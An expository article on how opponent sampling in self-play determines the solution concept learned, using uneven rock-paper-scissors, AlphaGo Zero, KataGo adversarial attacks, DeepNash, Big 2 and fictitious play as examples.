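# Opponent sampling in self-play as a choice of solution concept

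## Why the choice of opponents decides what is learned

In self-play, a game-playing program trains against current or earlier copies of itself. The idea goes back to Arthur Samuel's checkers program in the 1950s. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon used it to reach expert level at backgammon, and DeepMind's Go programs used it to surpass the best human players. Later systems used it for poker and the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II.

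Self-play is appealing because nobody has to supply a good opponent in advance, but it also provides no fixed standard for measuring progress. In most reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, the environment stays the same throughout, and a better program is one that collects more reward. In a game, the reward also depends on the opponent, which the training procedure chooses in self-play. It may always choose the latest copy of the program, choose all past copies equally often, or mostly choose the copies that the program still struggles to beat. Engineers often present such rules as a way to keep training stable, but the rules also help determine what the program becomes good at. It may learn to beat its immediate predecessor, do well on average, or hold up against the toughest possible opponent, or its strengths may keep shifting as training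 continues.

### Players, pools and equilibria

Training changes the *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each available action based on what the player can observe. In current systems the policy is a neural network, and every update to the network's weights makes a slightly different policy. A *checkpoint* is a frozen copy of the policy saved during training. The *opponent pool* is the set of policies the player may face, and the *opponent distribution* gives the probability of facing each one.

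*Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) shows why designers use a pool of opponents. The system keeps past checkpoints and draws one as the opponent at the start of each episode. While that opponent stays frozen, it is part of the environment, so the learner faces an ordinary single-player problem. If the opponent instead copied the learner's current policy, it would change with every update, and so would the problem the learner has to solve.

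The terms for the possible targets of a policy's training come from game theory. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard ones. A *pure strategy* is one definite way of playing, and a *mixed strategy* picks among pure strategies at random, with fixed probabilities. A whole trained network can also count as a single strategy. A mixture of networks then means picking at random, with fixed probabilities, which network will play before the game begins.

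Take a lopsided version of rock-paper-scissors. Rock always beats Scissors, but Paper beats Rock only 75% of the time, and Scissors beats Paper only 75% of the time. Equal choices split evenly. The win rates of the strategy on the left against the one at the top are:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| **Paper** | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| **Scissors** | 0% | 75% | 50% |

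A *best response* is a strategy with the highest expected payoff against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, Paper is the best response to Rock, Scissors to Paper, and Rock to Scissors. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. No pair of pure strategies in this game is an equilibrium, because at least one player could always do better by switching, so the equilibrium must be mixed.

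To find the equilibrium, we count payoffs as win rate minus one half, so that a tie is zero. Suppose the opponent plays Rock with probability r, Paper with probability p and Scissors with probability s. Then Rock earns s/2 − p/4, Paper earns (r − s)/4, and Scissors earns p/4 − r/2. If any of these were above zero, a player could profit by playing that move against the mixture, so in equilibrium 2s ≤ p, r ≤ s and p ≤ 2r. Together these give 2s ≤ p ≤ 2r ≤ 2s, so p = 2r = 2s. Since the probabilities add up to one, the only equilibrium is Rock 1/4, Paper 1/2, Scissors 1/4. Perhaps surprisingly, Rock gets only a quarter of the weight even though it has the only certain win in the game. Paper gets half because that much is needed to offset Rock's gains against Scissors.

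The *exploitability* of a strategy is how much more than the value of the game a best-responding opponent gets against it. Here the value is a 50% win rate, because both players have the same options. Pure Rock has an exploitability of 25 percentage points, since Paper wins 75% of the time against it, and pure Scissors has an exploitability of 50 points. Playing each move a third of the time reduces exploitability to 8.3 points, because Rock beats that mixture 58.3% of the time, and the equilibrium mixture reduces it to zero.

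More generally, in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, each player's equilibrium strategy is worst-case optimal. This guarantees little beyond not losing. Against an opponent who always plays Scissors, the equilibrium mixture wins half its games, while Rock wins all of them.

### Each opponent is an objective

A small change of notation shows why the opponent distribution matters so much. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo et al., 2019) describes a game as a function φ(v, w) that takes two agents, such as two sets of network weights, and returns how well v does against w. A positive value is a win for v, and swapping the agents flips the sign, so φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v). For example, φ can be v's win rate against w minus one half.

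Now hold w fixed. What remains, φ_w(v) = φ(v, w), is a function of v alone, and a learning algorithm can try to maximize it like any other. Each possible opponent therefore defines an objective, and a game with a million possible opponents contains a million objectives, which may pull in different directions. If training draws opponent w₁ with probability p₁, w₂ with probability p₂ and so on, then the learner's expected result is

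p₁φ(v, w₁) + p₂φ(v, w₂) + …

which is a weighted sum of those objectives. The opponent distribution is the list of weights. A designer who changes it has changed the function that training maximizes, even if the reward still reads "one point for a win".

The effect is easy to compute in uneven rock-paper-scissors. The table shows each pure strategy's expected score against four pools of opponents, when every member of a pool is equally likely to be drawn.

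| Pool | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock only | 50% | 75% | 0% | Paper |
| One of each | 58.3% | 50% | 41.7% | Rock |
| One Rock, two Papers, one Scissors | 50% | 50% | 50% | all tie |
| One Rock, three Papers, one Scissors | 45% | 50% | 55% | Scissors |

Against the pool with one of each, Rock scores (50 + 25 + 100)/3 = 58.3%. This is the best average available, and mixing in any other move would lower it. The *max-avg* strategy, which has the best average result against a fixed mixture of opponents, is therefore to play Rock every time. A learner that found this strategy would have met its objective perfectly, but it would lose 75% of its games to an opponent who noticed and played Paper.

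The lower rows are especially relevant to self-play. Extra copies of Paper do not change the game or its equilibrium. Balduzzi and colleagues prove more generally that adding agents that behave like existing ones, or like mixtures of them, leaves the geometry of the possible interactions unchanged. Extra copies do change the average over opponents. Two copies of Paper eliminate Rock's advantage, and three make Scissors the best choice. In self-play the pool is made up of checkpoints, so a learner that spends a long time playing like Paper adds many Paper-like checkpoints. Sampling uniformly from checkpoints is then very different from sampling uniformly from strategies.

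*A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (Hernandez, Denamganaï et al., 2020) shows the same dependence in trained networks, which became good at beating the opponents they trained against. Hernandez and colleagues ran one learning algorithm under several opponent rules in a ten-round rock-paper-scissors match whose players remember the last three rounds. They saved 100 checkpoints from each run and played them against one another. A learner that trained only against its current copy produced checkpoints that beat their immediate predecessors and lost to their immediate successors. One that trained against the more recent half of its history tended to beat that half but lost to checkpoints just older than the cut-off. One that trained against its whole history beat most of its earlier versions. The win rates come from a single run per rule, though Hernandez and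 colleagues describe them as representative of many.

### Games where the opponent makes no difference

There is one kind of game in which all this worry is unnecessary. Balduzzi and colleagues call a game *transitive* if a rating function f exists such that

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w).

Each agent v has a single number, f(v), and its result against w is the difference φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w). Against a fixed w, f(w) is constant, so the v that maximizes φ(v, w) also maximizes f(v). In their words, the choice of opponent "makes no difference to the solution". A weighted sum over many opponents does not change this, since it only subtracts a different constant.

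Win probabilities cannot grow without limit, so real ratings need a slight generalization. In a *monotonic* game, the result is an increasing function of the rating difference. The Elo system used in chess, for example, passes the difference through an S-shaped curve that flattens out near 0% and 100%. The same agent is still best against every opponent, and the same direction of change to the network's weights still improves results fastest, but the size of the measured improvement depends on the opponent. On the chess scale, a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A player who gains 100 points on an equal opponent goes from winning 50% of games to winning 64%. Against an opponent already 800 points behind, the same gain raises the win rate only from 99.0% to 99.4%, which is hard for a learner to detect given the randomness of individual games. So in games governed by a single rating,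 opponent sampling affects how fast training goes and whether it stalls, but not where it is headed. Playing against a current copy of oneself is then a good choice, because the opponent is always equally strong.

This conclusion depends on the rating. Zhang and colleagues use a weaker definition, under which a game is transitive if A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. That is enough to rank the players, but the choice of opponent still matters. Suppose A beats B 51% of the time, B beats C 99% of the time, and A beats C 60% of the time. A is the best player by any ranking, but a learner that trains only against C will choose B, because B beats C more often than A does.

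*Cyclic* games are the other extreme, and rock-paper-scissors is the standard example. In these games, the average of φ(v, w) over all opponents w is zero for every v, so an agent's gains against some opponents are balanced by losses against others, and no agent is better overall. Few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic, but Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game of the form φ is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. They define an agent's rating f(v) as its average result against a reference distribution over agents. The transitive part is f(v) − f(w), and the remainder is cyclic because it averages to zero for every agent. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) applies the same split to the preference data used in aligning language models, with a uniform reference distribution, and proves that the split is unique.

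When the three strategies in uneven rock-paper-scissors are weighted equally, the construction gives Rock a rating of +8.3 percentage points, Paper 0 and Scissors −8.3. Subtracting the rating differences from the actual results leaves an even cycle in which each winning strategy wins by 33.3 points. The game is therefore mostly a cycle, with a small advantage for Rock. The max-avg learner chooses Rock because it maximises the average result against the reference pool, and that average is the rating.

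A different reference distribution gives a different split between the transitive and cyclic parts. Under the equilibrium weights, every strategy averages exactly zero, so the ratings vanish and the same game is purely cyclic. How transitive a game looks therefore depends partly on the assumed population of players. It also depends on the units. A game that fits Elo perfectly has no cycles, but measuring it in win probabilities leaves a cyclic remainder, because win probability is an S-shaped function of the rating difference, not a linear one. Measuring it in log-odds, an alternative that Balduzzi and colleagues offer, removes the remainder. A non-zero cyclic part therefore suggests that a game may contain cycles but does not prove it, and one still has to look for an actual cycle.

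### The solution concept as a design choice

When a game has a cyclic part, "the best agent" does not fully describe what training should find. A *solution concept* defines which strategies, or mixtures of strategies, count as solutions. Coevolution researchers were discussing this well before large self-play systems appeared. Coevolutionary algorithms breed candidate solutions and evaluate them against other evolving candidates. Edwin de Jong's *The challenge of accurate evaluation* treats self-play as a special case of coevolution. Coevolution also has the same difficulty with evaluation. According to *Coevolutionary Principles* (Popovici, Bucci and colleagues, 2012), these algorithms work on problems that have no known function for scoring a candidate by itself.

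An algorithm implements some solution concept whether or not its designer chose one. This point emerged from a line of work that includes Sevan Ficici's 2004 doctoral thesis at Brandeis University, *Solution concepts in coevolutionary algorithms*. Because of it, the Encyclopedia of Machine Learning's entry *Solution Concept* (2010) advises designers to check whether the set of individuals to which an algorithm can converge matches the concept they intended. Service (2008), in *Co-optimization*, reports a suggestion from the theoretical literature that familiar failures of coevolution, such as cycling and over-specialization, often come from implementing the wrong concept. If so, the optimizer may be working well but solving a problem the designer did not intend.

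Service also notes that a solution concept determines the form of an answer as well as its quality. Under *maximum expected utility*, the answer is the single candidate with the best expected result against a randomly drawn test. This is the max-avg idea, and Service counts it among the most common concepts in the coevolution literature. Under Nash equilibrium, the answer is a probability distribution for each player. A third concept, borrowed from multi-objective optimization, keeps every candidate that no other candidate matches or beats on every test. *Solution as Set of Maximal Candidates* points out that for rock-paper-scissors this means keeping all three strategies, and the same holds for the uneven version. The uneven game therefore has at least three defensible answers: Rock under maximum expected utility, a mixture of a quarter, a half and a quarter under Nash equilibrium, and all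 three strategies under the third concept.

Self-play researchers also disagree about this. Hernandez and colleagues (2020) define the solution as the policy with the highest expected reward against all possible other policies, and treat the opponent pool as a manageable substitute for that set. *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020) argues that one must first clarify what self-play should find, and chooses a mixed Nash equilibrium. In a transitive game, both definitions would select the same agent. In uneven rock-paper-scissors, the solution is Rock under the first definition and a mixture that plays Rock a quarter of the time under the second.

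The choice of solution concept matters partly because it determines whether an algorithm's answers must improve as it learns more. *Monotonic solution concepts in coevolution* (Ficici, 2005) considers an algorithm that never forgets its discoveries and periodically reports its best solution. Even then, the concept that the conventional coevolutionary algorithm implements does not guarantee that the reports will improve.

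Uneven rock-paper-scissors shows how this can happen. Suppose the algorithm discovers Rock, then Paper, then Scissors, and each time reports the strategy with the best average against everything found so far. It first reports Rock, then switches to Paper when Paper is discovered, because Paper averages 62.5% and Rock 37.5%. When Scissors is discovered, Rock's average rises to 58.3% and the algorithm reports Rock again, although it had already discarded Rock and Rock still loses to Paper. If the algorithm instead reports an equilibrium of the known strategies, the sequence is Rock, Paper, and then a mixture of all three. It cannot return to pure Rock, because Paper remains among the known strategies and still beats Rock, whatever is discovered later.

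### What to ask of a training procedure

The opponent distribution does not settle the solution concept by itself. To work out what a self-play procedure approximates, one has to know three things about it:

- which opponents the learner meets, and how often;
- what the procedure keeps at the end, whether the last policy, the average of all the policies it went through, or a whole population;
- how the game is built, and above all how much of it is cyclic.

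What the procedure keeps is the easiest of these to overlook. If a learner meets opponents in exactly the equilibrium proportions, all three strategies tie at 50%, and the learner has no reason to prefer the equilibrium mixture to pure Rock, so good opponents do not guarantee a safe agent. Conversely, a learner that cycles through Rock, Paper, Paper and Scissors is exploitable at every moment, but its *average policy*, here a random draw from those four, is exactly the equilibrium. Fictitious play, which repeatedly best-responds to the uniform mixture of all past strategies, relies on averages of this kind. Other procedures keep the population and use a separate component, the meta-solver, to compute the weights. In a transitive game, if the learner has improved steadily, the last policy is the best one and averaging only brings back weaker play.

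An algorithm may also find an equilibrium and then drift away from it. *Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms* (Benford and Lehre, 2025) studies when a coevolutionary algorithm reliably keeps an equilibrium it has found. As the title indicates, the result is limited to strict equilibria, in which a player who deviates always does worse. The equilibrium of uneven rock-paper-scissors is not strict, because every strategy earns the same payoff against it. Non-strict equilibria are typical of games that need mixed strategies.

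The structure of the game is the hardest of the three to establish, because nobody can play all possible agents against each other. Researchers see results only among the agents they have trained, and Balduzzi and colleagues warn that an agent that appears dominated may belong to a cycle that is only partly present in the pool. For example, in a pool of only Rock and Paper, Paper ranks first. The cycle appears only if training produces Scissors, and that depends on the opponents the learner has been meeting.

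## Playing only the latest opponent: from Go to Stratego

The simplest way to choose opponents is to always play the newest version of the learner. Balduzzi and colleagues describe this form of self-play as a loop that freezes the current agent, finds an agent that does better against it, and repeats with the new agent. This relies on the assumption that an agent that beats its predecessor also beats every earlier agent, which holds in transitive games but can fail in others.

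Two different procedures go by this name. In one, the learner trains against a frozen copy of itself until it finds a full best response, and only then replaces the copy. In the other, the learner and the opponent are the same network, so each small step toward better play changes both. The first is easier to analyze, but most large systems do something closer to the second.

### Full best responses

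Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, considers two players who each best-respond to the other's previous policy. The policies may never stop changing, but if they do, the players have reached a Nash equilibrium, because each policy is then a best response to the other player's current policy.

In uneven rock-paper-scissors, a learner that starts with Rock moves to Paper, then to Scissors, then back to Rock, and repeats this forever. Each policy loses at least 75% of its games to the next one. The learner's average policy over time is not an equilibrium either, because it plays each move a third of the time and Rock wins 58.3% of its games against that mixture. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors the same cycle averages to exactly the equilibrium, and Schmid warns that this coincidence could lead a reader to think that averaging always works.

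A learner that answers each pure strategy with a pure best response, which always exists, can cycle even when the game has an equilibrium in pure strategies. Schmid shows this by adding a fourth move, Water, which draws against everything. If both players choose Water, neither can gain by switching. The learner still cycles through Rock, Paper and Scissors, because each of these moves loses to another, and a winning reply is better than a draw.

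Cycles can arise even when the players take turns and see everything. In Schmid's example, the first player goes left or right, and the second player sees the choice and replies. Suppose the second player has one winning and one losing reply on each side, and the first player currently goes left. The second player's best response must include the winning reply on the left, but can include either reply on the right, because the game never gets there. If it includes the losing one, the first player's best response is to go right. The second player must then switch to the winning reply on the right, but may also switch to the losing reply on the left, which no longer affects the result. This can go on forever, although the second player could win every game by choosing the winning reply on both sides.

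A *subgame-perfect* response removes the arbitrary part by playing as well as possible from every position, including positions that the current opponent never allows. Schmid notes that with such responses, the sequence does reach optimal policies in games of perfect information, where nothing is hidden. This works because the right final move does not depend on how the players got there. After one round of responses, every final move is therefore correct. After two rounds, the moves just before the end are correct too, and so on back to the start.

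This argument fails in games with hidden information. In poker, whether to call a final bet depends on which hands the opponent would have bet with earlier, so a player cannot work out the last move before working out the earlier ones.

### Small steps against the current copy

Smaller steps avoid the sudden jumps from Rock to Paper, but the policy still does not settle. Suppose the learner plays Rock, Paper and Scissors with probabilities r, p and s. A common update raises the logarithm of each probability in proportion to that move's payoff against the current policy, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. By the payoff formulas from the equilibrium calculation, Rock's payoff plus twice Paper's plus Scissors' is zero, whatever the probabilities are. So in the limit of very small steps, ln r + 2 ln p + ln s stays constant, and so does r·p²·s.

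At the equilibrium of a quarter, a half and a quarter, this product is 1/64. A learner that starts with a third on each move has a product of 1/81, so it can never reach the equilibrium and instead circles it at a distance that depends on where it began. With steps of ordinary size, the product shrinks and the learner slowly spirals outward. The average over many slow loops approaches the equilibrium, unlike the average of full best responses, but the last policy depends on where in the loop training stopped.

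*Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* reports such orbits in experiments on rock-paper-scissors and Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. It also cites a classical result that gradient steps against the current opponent do converge in *strictly convex-concave* games, where each player's payoff is a strictly curved function of that player's own strategy, so changing the strategy brings diminishing returns. In rock-paper-scissors, the payoff is linear in the player's own probabilities, so nothing slows the learner as it passes the equilibrium.

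### Which copy did AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero play?

DeepMind's Go programs are the best-known successes of this approach. *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* lists both AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero as training against the best past agent, but according to the original papers, only AlphaGo Zero did.

AlphaGo Zero saved a checkpoint every 1,000 training steps. Each checkpoint played 400 games against the best player so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. The best player then generated the next 25,000 training games by playing both sides. The methods section of *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes this procedure, although a figure caption in the paper refers to the latest network instead of the best one. AlphaZero dropped the test and kept a single network, which it updated continually,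 generating games with the latest weights (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

The 55% threshold protects against noise. In 400 games between equal players, the win rate has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so a checkpoint that is no better than the current best rarely passes. The threshold does not prevent cycles, because each checkpoint plays only the current best. In uneven rock-paper-scissors, Paper would pass against Rock, Scissors against Paper, and Rock against Scissors.

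AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days, so dropping the test did not stop it from becoming stronger. But the match does not isolate the effect of the opponent rule, because other parts of the training had also changed.

Both programs chose moves by Monte Carlo tree search instead of computing a full best response. The search looks ahead through many possible continuations, using the network to suggest moves and judge positions for both sides. Training then moves the network toward the moves the search preferred. AlphaGo Zero also added random noise to the search and varied its first 30 moves, so that training games reached a wider range of positions. This matters because, as in the left-or-right game, a player can leave a bad reply uncorrected as long as nobody reaches the position where it would be played.

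Go and chess suit this kind of training because good play does not require randomization when there is no hidden information, strength against one opponent carries over well to others, and a copy of equal strength gives a clear learning signal. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly, without the oscillations or forgetting that earlier work had led people to expect. But they measured this with Elo ratings, which give each player one number and therefore cannot represent a cycle. The ratings also covered only the programs in the evaluation games.

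### The attacks on KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program that trains in the AlphaZero style and plays far above human level. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for its weaknesses by freezing it and training a second program, the *adversary*, solely to beat it. The adversary started from random weights and played early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones, and finally versions that searched more before each move. When it looked ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies with KataGo's own network. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not use its weights.

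The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. Wang and colleagues then blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained a new adversary. This one lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until the move before.

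This *cyclic* attack, named for the ring, won all 1,048 test games against the patched KataGo playing without search. Against the original KataGo, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. At ten million positions per move, the adversary still won 72%, though over only 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

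The adversary plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it. The results therefore form a cycle: the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the amateurs, and the amateurs beat the adversary. Wang and colleagues contrast this with an earlier argument that games like Go become more transitive as players improve. That may be true of players who are trying to be good at Go in general, but it does not hold for every opponent.

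An adversary's win rate gives a lower bound on exploitability, since a best response would do at least as well. If the players share the colors equally, the value of the game is a 50% win rate, so the adversary's 97.3% implies an exploitability of at least 47 points out of 50. KataGo with 4,096 positions per move is therefore almost as exploitable as a program that always resigns. Schmid makes a similar comparison for chess to show that exploitability alone does not describe how strong a player is. KataGo is excellent against nearly every opponent it would normally meet, but very poor against one trained to find its mistakes.

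The attack also shows that small-step self-play can miss effective responses to the previous network. The cyclic adversary is an approximate best response to KataGo. If each round of KataGo's training had found a full best response to the previous network, the sequence would have included a strategy at least as effective as this attack. But in AlphaZero-style training, the learner and its opponent evaluate positions with the same network. When that network misevaluates the ring, training does not steer the learner toward capturing it.

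Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to remove the weakness. KataGo's developers had started a small share of its self-play games from positions that contained such rings. Tseng and colleagues tried to break the result, and they also ran a defense of their own in which KataGo and an adversary trained in alternation for nine rounds. For a third defense, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional design. New adversaries beat every version:

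| Defended program | Win rate of new adversaries | Positions KataGo or its replacement searched per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 47% | 4,096 |
| The same training, December 2023 | 91% and 65% (two attacks) | 512 and 4,096 |
| With positions from newer attacks, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| After nine rounds against adversaries | 81% and 42% (two attacks) | 512 and 65,536 |
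| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

Wang and colleagues reported the May 2023 result, and Tseng and colleagues reported the others. The 91% attack against the December 2023 version works differently, by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no reason.

The nine-round defense is the most directly relevant to opponent sampling. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. With a moderate amount of search, the final version beat every adversary it had trained against, but it still lost to new ones. The attacks varied in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. KataGo apparently had to learn each variation separately, although a human would see them as versions of one trick. Adding adversaries to the pool therefore protected KataGo against those adversaries but only partly against similar ones. The partial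 protection was still useful, since one of the new attacks won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move but only 4% when it searched 4,096.

Because the vision transformer was vulnerable too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness. Playing only one opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning may discourage exploration. This is plausible, but they did not train a comparable Go program against a varied population, so their experiments cannot separate the effect of the opponent from that of other features of AlphaZero-style training. They suggest that training a population of policies, or using the approach of DeepNash, might find and remove such weaknesses automatically. DeepNash, DeepMind's program for the board game Stratego, still learns by playing its current self.

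### Making the last policy converge

In Stratego, players hide the identities of their pieces, so a good player has to bluff and has to randomize to keep opponents from guessing. Training against the latest copy should therefore be prone to the cycling seen in rock-paper-scissors. DeepNash addresses this by changing the reward, while still training against the latest copy.

The change is a form of *regularization*, a penalty for moving too far from some reference policy. Suppose the current policy chooses an action with probability x and the reference policy chooses it with probability ρ. The learner then trains on

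payoff − τ ln(x/ρ),

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. An action that the learner uses more often than the reference does becomes less attractive, and one that it neglects becomes more attractive. This supplies the curvature that rock-paper-scissors lacks. In the limit of small steps, the learner now spirals inward and comes to rest, while still playing nobody but its current copy.

The learner settles slightly off the equilibrium because the penalty pulls it toward the reference. In uneven rock-paper-scissors, with τ = 0.1 and a reference that plays each move a third of the time, it settles at 32.5% Rock, 45.9% Paper and 21.6% Scissors. The best reply, Paper, beats this mixture by 2.7 points, whereas Rock beats the reference by 8.3 points.

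Training again with the resting point as the new reference brings the policy closer to the equilibrium. After four such rounds, every probability is within one point of the equilibrium, and exploitability is down to about half a point. Once the learner reaches the equilibrium, its policy matches the reference, so the penalty is zero and further rounds change nothing. DeepNash trains this way, moving the reference each time it reaches a resting point.

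*Magnetic mirror descent*, a related algorithm, includes two penalties in each update. One keeps the new policy close to the current policy, limiting the step size. The other pulls the new policy toward a reference policy called the magnet. If the magnet stays fixed, the last policy converges to the equilibrium of the penalized game, as in the first round above. Reaching the equilibrium of the original game requires weakening the pull over time or moving the magnet.

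These methods qualify the claim that the opponent distribution determines what a learner approximates. An ordinary learner and a regularized one can both play every game against the current copy, yet the first cycles forever while the second approaches an equilibrium, because their rewards differ. The ordinary learner is rewarded only for beating the current copy. The regularized learner is also penalized for abandoning moves that the reference policy uses, even when those moves do badly against the current copy.

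The guarantees apply most directly to small games, where a program can compute payoffs exactly and store a separate probability for every decision. Stratego is much too large for this. Wang and colleagues estimate that its game tree is 10¹⁷⁵ times the size of Go's, and computing exact exploitability requires finding a best response over the whole tree. The theory is therefore a good reason to expect DeepNash to be hard to exploit, but nobody can measure how close its final network is to an equilibrium. An attack like the one used on KataGo could show that the network is far from equilibrium but could not confirm that it is close.

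### Current and past opponents in Big 2

*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (Patwa, 2026) compares training against the latest policy with training against past checkpoints. Big 2 is a card game in which four players race to empty their hands. Patwa trained programs under three rules for choosing opponents. In the first, the current policy played all four seats. In the second, the opponents came from earlier checkpoints of the same run. In the third, the learner trained only against Smart, a program with hand-written rules.

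Patwa then tested each trained program in 1,000 games against three copies of one fixed opponent. The opponents were Smart, Random, which picks any legal play, and Greedy, which plays the weakest legal combination. A player equal to its opponents would win 25% of the time. Patwa trained the programs with PPO, a widely used method that limits how far the policy can change in one update.

| Opponents during training | Wins against Random | Wins against Greedy | Wins against Smart |
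|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Past checkpoints | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |

Training against the current policy also beat training against past checkpoints with another learning algorithm, by 3.7 to 6.1 points. According to Patwa, the learner gains less from playing old checkpoints because it can already punish their mistakes. *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* likewise found that learners in a small soccer game improved most slowly against random past opponents, and gave much the same reason.

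The PPO gaps are small. If the test games are independent, each gap between the first two rows is less than two standard errors, and those standard errors cover only the randomness of the test games. Each result also comes from a single training run, and another run could do somewhat better or worse. Training took only a few hours on a laptop, and Patwa notes that the variety of old checkpoints might help over a longer run.

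The last row is perhaps the most surprising. Training only against Smart produced the worst score in the Smart column. With enough training it should produce the best, because the test matches the training objective exactly. Patwa suggests that a predictable opponent keeps leading the game into the same few situations, so the learner explores too little. The opponent distribution determines both what the learner tries to maximize and which situations it practices, and over a short run the practice can matter more.

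None of these numbers measures exploitability, because Random, Greedy and Smart are fixed opponents that do not look for the learner's weaknesses. A high score against them does not rule out a weakness, just as Rock's good average against one of each move does not protect it from Paper. Testing the Big 2 programs for such a weakness would require freezing each program and training new opponents against it, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo.

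Even then the result would be harder to interpret, because Big 2 has four players. Schmid notes that with more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees a fixed result against every opponent. The experiment does suggest that playing the current copy is an efficient way to get good at beating ordinary opponents in limited time.

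## Responding to all past opponents equally: fictitious self-play in poker

DeepNash stops the cycling by changing the reward. An older method, *fictitious play*, changes the opponent instead, so that each new policy responds to everything the opponent has played so far, with equal weight on every round. George W. Brown proposed it in a 1949 report for the RAND Corporation and published it in 1951.

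In each round of fictitious play, each player treats the record of the opponent's past choices as a mixed strategy and plays a best response to it. Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, points out that Brown had the players take turns, so the second player could respond to the first player's latest move. In most later work, both players choose at once. Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that under both versions the exploitability of each player's average strategy approaches zero in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies.

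### Eight rounds, and two different results

Suppose both players of uneven rock-paper-scissors start with Rock and break ties between two best responses by choosing the move they did not just play. They then always make the same move, so one record covers both players. The last two columns give exploitability in percentage points.

| Round | Move | Rock, Paper, Scissors so far | Shares | Average policy | Last policy |
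|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 25.0 | 25 |
| 2 | Paper | 1, 1, 0 | 50%, 50%, 0% | 12.5 | 25 |
| 3 | Paper | 1, 2, 0 | 33%, 67%, 0% | 8.3 | 25 |
| 4 | Paper | 1, 3, 0 | 25%, 75%, 0% | 6.3 | 25 |
| 5 | Scissors | 1, 3, 1 | 20%, 60%, 20% | 5.0 | 50 |
| 6 | Scissors | 1, 3, 2 | 17%, 50%, 33% | 4.2 | 50 |
| 7 | Rock | 2, 3, 2 | 29%, 43%, 29% | 3.6 | 25 |
| 8 | Rock | 3, 3, 2 | 38%, 38%, 25% | 3.1 | 25 |

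Four Papers follow in rounds 9 to 12, and then the pattern of two Scissors, two Rocks and four Papers that began in round 5 repeats. These are the equilibrium proportions, so the shares of Rock, Paper and Scissors move toward a quarter, a half and a quarter. After 100 rounds the record contains 25 Rocks, 51 Papers and 24 Scissors, and no opponent can win more than 50.25% of games against that mix.

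The last policy never improves in this way, because each new move is chosen only to maximize the average payoff against all earlier moves. The move in round 100 is Paper, which is as exploitable as it was in round 2.

An engineer who stops training at that point and keeps only the last policy therefore doesn't have the strategy described in Robinson's theorem, which is a mixture of all 100 policies. To play that mixture, the engineer has to keep every policy and draw one at random before each game, or train another network to imitate the mixture. The last policy does still perform well on average against its predecessors, as Hernandez and colleagues' whole-history learner did.

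Robinson's proof explains why the average succeeds where the individual policies do not. For every pure strategy, imagine a running total of what it would have earned against the opponent's record. The gap between the two players' best totals, divided by the number of rounds, measures how far the averages are from equilibrium. Now cut the history into long stretches of equal length:

- If some strategy is never a best response during a stretch, the players are in effect playing a smaller game without it. Robinson assumes that the theorem already holds for smaller games, so the gap grows only slightly.
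- If every strategy is a best response at some point in the stretch, the totals must lie close together at the end, because they can drift only so far apart in one stretch. This limits the gap to a fixed size, however long the earlier history was.

In both cases the gap grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so their ratio goes to zero. The argument starts with games with a single strategy and extends to games of any finite size.

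### How slowly the average converges

The tie-breaking rule used in the table happens to make exploitability fall quickly. If the players instead keep their current move until another is strictly better, they play 1 Rock, 4 Papers, 4 Scissors, 8 Rocks, 20 Papers, 12 Scissors, 16 Rocks and 36 Papers. After 100 rounds, the average has an exploitability of 2.25 points, nine times as much as under the table's rule. Exploitability after t rounds is 25/t points under the table's rule and about 25/√t under this one, so reaching a quarter of a point takes roughly 10,000 rounds instead of 100.

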